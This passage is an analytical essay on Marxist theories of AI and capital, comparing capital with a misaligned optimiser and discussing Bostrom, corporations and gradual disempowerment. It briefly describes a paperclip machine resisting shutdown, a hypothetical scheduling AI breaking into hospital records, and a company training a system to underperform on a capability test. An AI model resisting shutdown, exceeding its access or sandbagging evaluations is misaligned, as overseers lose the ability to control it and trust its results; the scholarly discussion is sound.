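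Similarly, human labour in Song's model shrinks whenever AGI takes over tasks faster than new fields of work appear. If AGI took over 10% of the remaining human tasks every year, the total range of tasks would have to grow by about 11% a year to make up for it.

Past forecasts of mass unemployment are a reason for caution. Socialist Studies recalls that in 1978 a Professor Stonier told a British government review that within 30 years a tenth of the labour force would meet all the country's material needs. Thirty years later, most people still had jobs. But displaced workers could find new jobs because there was still plenty of work that machines could not do, whereas an AGI can by definition do the full range of intellectual work. A reader commenting on Milanovic's essay also points out that the taste for human work might fade among people who grow up with AI-made writing and music.

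Milanovic reaches a similar result without relying on Marx. In neoclassical economics, the mainstream approach, profit does not have to come from labour, but firms still need customers. If nobody earns wages and governments do not redistribute income on a huge scale, it is unclear who would buy what the machines make. Another reader of the essay objects, citing the Polish economist Michał Kalecki's argument that profits equal investment plus what capitalists consume. On this view, the economy could stabilise after an initial slump, with owners buying from one another.

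Kalecki's point answers the worry about customers but not Marx's claim about where value comes from. Doubly free AGIs would help a little with both, because they would be customers as well as workers. In the 15% example, they spend their £5 million on electricity, computing power and bandwidth, and owners would have to consume or invest the other £15 million. People without wages or property would have no part in this spending, so kettle makers would lose most of their market, while power stations and data centres would keep theirs.

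## Capital compared with a misaligned optimiser

An economy that kept its data centres running while people went without wages would look misaligned to a researcher on AI risk, meaning that it would be very good at reaching a goal hardly anyone would choose. Capital resembles a misaligned system because no sum of money would complete the circuit M-C-M′. But people who draw the comparison may mean that capital behaves like an optimiser, that AI is a power of capital, or that capital and AI are the same thing.

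### Which claim Kjøsen makes

Kjøsen's 2013 article comes close to the claim about optimising by describing a process with a single aim and no mind of its own, but it does not call that process an AI. In computing, an optimiser is a system that searches possible actions for those that best meet an objective. Capital, as Kjøsen describes it, does not search. Firms try things, and competition ruins firms that make too little profit. The outcome can look like the result of a search, although nobody has compared the options for the economy as a whole.

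Kjøsen shares the thesis that AI is "the power of autonomous capital" with his two co-authors on *Inhuman Power*. The book presents AI as the culmination of the estrangement that Marx described in 1844, the point at which "the market-system assumes a life of its own". It is more careful about the present, which it calls "actually-existing AI-capitalism", after the phrase the left once used for the Soviet bloc's version of socialism. It allows that AI-capitalism may stall or collapse as the Soviet bloc did.

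The British philosopher Nick Land claims that capitalism and AI are heading toward the same end. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, Land (2014) told a conference that this identity was the only question that had guided his work for twenty years. His evidence is that people who build intelligent machines and people who defend free markets keep arriving at the same idea, that order can arise without a planner. He mentions Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, which drew analogies between market economies and research on complex systems, and robots whose complex behaviour emerges from simple parts. He then asks whether it is useful to separate the two sides at all.

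This is weak evidence that capitalism and AI are identical, because ant colonies also organise themselves without a planner and are neither markets nor computers. The Dangerous Maybe's *Capitalism Is Artificial Intelligence* considers reading Land's statement that the two "are the same thing" as true by definition, like "capitalism is capitalism". If so, the statement needs no evidence, but it also can't be used to predict what AI will do.

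Kjøsen and his co-authors do not go as far as Land. If AI is a power of capital, then capital existed before AI and could exist without it.

### Land as a warning to the left

The co-authors use Land against left accelerationism. According to Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) of *Inhuman Power*, they criticise *Inventing the Future* by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, Paul Mason's *Postcapitalism* and Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*. These writers hope to detach advanced technology from capitalism and use it to free people from work. In New Proposals, Sam Popowich quotes *Inhuman Power*'s summary of Land's opposite conclusion, that the merging of capital and AI leads to "capital's emancipation from the human". In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land accuses Srnicek and Williams of drawing a "wholly artificial distinction" between capitalism and technological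 acceleration.

Land welcomes this prospect, according to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, whereas Kjøsen and his co-authors want to prevent it. They take from him the suspicion that accelerating a technology that firms develop to cut labour costs may not make it a means of liberation. Kjøsen and Steinhoff repeat the point in their introduction to *New Proposals*. They observe that the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects machines to transform even death but still expects a need for "business models", and they warn that acceleration could lead to superintelligent business models. The co-authors cannot accept all of Land's argument, however, because if capitalism and AI were the same thing, the "Communist AI" discussed at the end of the book would be a contradiction in terms.

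The book's forecast for humanity is close to Land's. Khreiche quotes its remark that AGI might leave humanity "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". People would become outdated by joining what Marx called the surplus population, those whom machines have put out of work and no employer needs. If AGI could do every job more cheaply, this population would include everyone who lives by working. The publisher's page for Dyer-Witheford and colleagues' book adds a second possibility, that people become "transhumans working for a wage". Workers who enhanced their brains or bodies would then take the jobs of those who refused. Both outcomes depend on AGI arriving under capitalism, and the co-authors leave open whether it will.

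### Bostrom's machine and the business corporation

The best-known account of AI risk starts with a machine and does not involve profit or ownership. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases it on two theses. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence alone would not make a system kind. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, intelligent systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal.

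The usual example of a misaligned optimiser is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Even if it understood that its makers wanted only enough for the office, it would still have a reason to stop them from switching it off and to use the metal in their cars for paperclips.

Several writers have compared business corporations to a misaligned optimiser. The novelist Charles Stross, whose fiction Kjøsen mentions, has described corporations as AIs in slow motion. Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, made the reverse comparison. In an essay quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he wrote that the superintelligence Silicon Valley imagines is really "no-holds-barred capitalism". That may explain why technology executives find the paperclip machine so easy to picture, but it is not evidence that such a machine would be harmless, since a fear can be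 correct even if people hold it for a bad reason.

*Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* examines the argument that corporations are "a kind of misaligned superintelligence" because they outperform individuals at many kinds of thinking and pursue profit, which differs from the goals of humanity as a whole. Some people conclude that society should control corporations much more tightly or abolish them.

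The most detailed reply is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, on Arbital, a reference site that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first theorists of AI risk, helped to found. It grants that a corporation has superhuman ability at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010 could have done little more than pick its best player, who would have lost to the world champion. Hiring more people also doesn't make anyone think faster, whereas a paperclip machine could run faster, rewrite its own methods and make copies of itself that cooperated perfectly.

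Arbital's other argument is that people's own motives limit what a corporation will do for profit. A manager may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison, and if a company had a rival's chief executive killed, the people who took the risk would not get most of the benefit. Even a tobacco company is made up of people who would object to being turned into paperclips. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* similarly concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited, collective sense.

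This is a convincing objection to calling corporations superintelligent, but it has a mixed effect on Kjøsen's position, which concerns capital as a whole. Capital is even less like Bostrom's machine than a corporation is, because it has no directors to make plans. But Arbital's point about motives depends on corporations being made up of people, and Kjøsen and his co-authors are asking what happens when corporations no longer are.

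### Firms without people

Scott Alexander explores that question in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), where he imagines a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families and the chief executive wants a yacht. The firm replaces each of them with software or robots because it is profitable. An automated fund then buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials for other automated firms. Every step improves the firm's finances, but by the end the firm serves no human purpose.

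Alexander doubts that a whole economy could go this way except by accident. A company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to dig up steel could in principle trade with each other forever. But the first companies had to sell to people, later ones had to sell to those companies, and people remain the final shareholders. He worries, though, that small errors could build up. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from a customer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no customer wants. He also mentions a plan for floating platforms halfway between New York and London, which would exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. The plan is part of the same race for speed as the cable that Manzerolle and Kjøsen described in 2012.

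He calls the essay "inspired by" Land but warns that he may have misread Land. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the essay. It is the closest work to Kjøsen's in the AI-risk literature, partly because Land's ideas reached both.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot function without people. In the United States, payments for labour make up around 60% of national output and consumer spending around 70%. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI revenue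 to have the same effect. Firms and governments that kept people in charge would lose ground to those that did not.

Much of this could come from *Inhuman Power*, but the two accounts differ on the present. Kulveit and colleagues call today's systems "fairly aligned" with what people want, without claiming those systems are just. For a Marxist, capital's dependence on workers is also the source of their exploitation. In the Cleveland Review of Books, Ecker makes this objection to AI-safety thinking generally, arguing that talk of future misalignment assumes human purposes govern the world now. Both descriptions can be true of the same bus driver. Her employer profits from her work, and because he needs it, she can win concessions by striking. If an AGI takes her job, her employer no longer exploits her, but she also loses her bargaining power.

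Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, faults the paper by Kulveit and colleagues for technological determinism, arguing that its feedback loops all make matters worse and that it leaves out conflict and people's ability to organise. This is partly unfair, since the paper does discuss strikes, boycotts and revolutions, though mainly to explain how AI would weaken them. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of advanced AI to set off social upheaval, which could redirect the technology before it arrives. Jedlička's objection also applies to the autopilot assumption in Kjøsen's 2013 article, but it has less force against the 2019 book. In an August 2019 interview, DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford*, Dyer-Witheford lists the seven kinds of conflict over AI that he and his co-authors identify, including disputes in Amazon warehouses and protests by technology workers against military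 contracts.

### If the machines obey

Kjøsen does not directly compare capital with a misaligned AI, so the comparison in this table comes from outside his work. Ecker does make the comparison directly, relying on Best's book.

| | Capital (Kjøsen and the 2019 book) | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Misaligned AGI (Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What holds the goal | The circuit M-C-M′, through the roles people fill | No single agent; the incentives of firms, states and cultures | The AI system itself |
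| Where the goal comes from | Private ownership and competition | Institutions that people built for various purposes | Designers who fail to give the system the goal they intended |
| Whether it needs people | Yes, unless machines can take over every role | Less as AI replaces them | Only until it can maintain itself |
| Why it harms people | Nobody will buy the labour they live by selling | Institutions stop needing them | They are in its way, or hold resources it can use |
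| What would stop it | Ending production for profit | Coordination and new institutions | A goal that matches what people want, or reliable control |

The danger Kjøsen describes would remain even if engineers learned to make AGI perfectly obedient to its owners. Suppose a bus company buys an AGI that follows its director's wishes exactly. She wants lower costs, so it replaces the drivers, and every rival company does the same. The drivers then have no wages, even though nothing has malfunctioned. An AGI that pursued some goal of its own, by contrast, could lock out the director as easily as the drivers, and it would be just as dangerous if the drivers owned the company as a cooperative.

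The two dangers are harder to separate in the book's most extreme scenario, in which capital outlives humanity. AGIs would then have to own property and work for wages on their own account, so they would not be anyone's obedient tools. Obedient AGIs would still have owners, who could always stop investing and spend their money instead. Mass redundancy could therefore happen without any loss of control over AI, but capitalism could continue without human beings only if that control were lost.

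Even if machines are obedient, their owners might not be safe for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also expect that owners who leave decisions to AI will outcompete those who insist on checking them.

Ownership also cannot explain everything an AI system might do. Suppose the AI system that plans the bus company's timetables breaks into a hospital's records to find out when patients will need to travel. The director did not ask for this and would not have wanted it, because the company could face prosecution. Competition might explain why she used the system before anyone could fully control it, but not why it broke into the records. A single break-in would also be weak evidence for Bostrom's account, because a system can act against its owner's wishes without having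 any lasting goal of its own.

Kjøsen's argument also implies that rival companies cannot restrain themselves, however worried their directors are. Suppose the leading AI companies agreed not to build systems above a certain level of ability. A company that cheated would gain on those that kept to the agreement, and cheating would be easy if it could train its system to do badly on the test the companies used. The limit on the working day, Marx's example of a successful limit, was a law that inspectors could enforce. Even a strict agreement would deal mainly with loss of control, and a company could stay well below the limit and still sell systems that replace bus drivers.

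### Communist AI, alignment and regulation

Technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, directly addresses Bostrom's problem. Kulveit and colleagues consider it insufficient for the problem they describe. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and restricting AI ownership of assets. Restricting ownership would also rule out the waged AGIs that capitalism without people would need. Kulveit and colleagues expect such rules to be stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profits, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that do not adopt it will have an advantage over those that do.

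Dyer-Witheford and colleagues have less faith in regulation, and they discuss "Communist AI" in their conclusion. As *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* describes it, society would expropriate the companies that own AI, put the technology under collective ownership and run it for general use. People would still work, but for much shorter hours. The co-authors do not assume that a new owner could simply take over the existing machinery. They draw on Jasper Bernes, who objects to sorting technologies into good ones, such as antibiotics, and bad ones, such as nuclear weapons, because each belongs to a larger network. A system that a retailer designed to speed up warehouse staff might be of little use to staff who wanted to slow down.

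They also argue that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would not be enough. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that it would leave people powerless and at the mercy of the firms that own AI. Kulveit and colleagues similarly object that a state which hands out AI wealth gains economic leverage over its citizens. Their objection also applies to Communist AI if the collective owner is a state, which could then draw its income from machines as an oil state does from oil. Keeping some necessary work for people, as the book proposes, would preserve part of their leverage.

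The co-authors disagree about where Communist AI should lead. Dyer-Witheford said in the same interview that some of them are interested in a communist transhumanism, while he leans towards degrowth, a planned reduction in production and energy use. He did not name them, but Kjøsen's introduction with Steinhoff to the New Proposals issue suggests that Kjøsen is closer to the transhumanist side. Kjøsen and Steinhoff argue that Marxism and transhumanism are opposed only for historical reasons, and that early socialists such as Alexander Bogdanov held transhumanist ideas. Jeffrey Noonan, a contributor to the same issue, argues that the two cannot be combined, because transhumanists want to overcome the limits of organic life while Marxists want to overcome the oppression of class society. Khreiche complains that the book treats the environmental side of AI only briefly, although it finds more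 promise in ecological movements than in a basic income.

Expropriation would not solve the technical problem either. A workers' cooperative that trained an AGI would need the same methods as OpenAI to find out what goals the system was really pursuing. If the cooperative were in a communist country with capitalist rivals, it would also be under pressure to deploy the system before those methods were ready.
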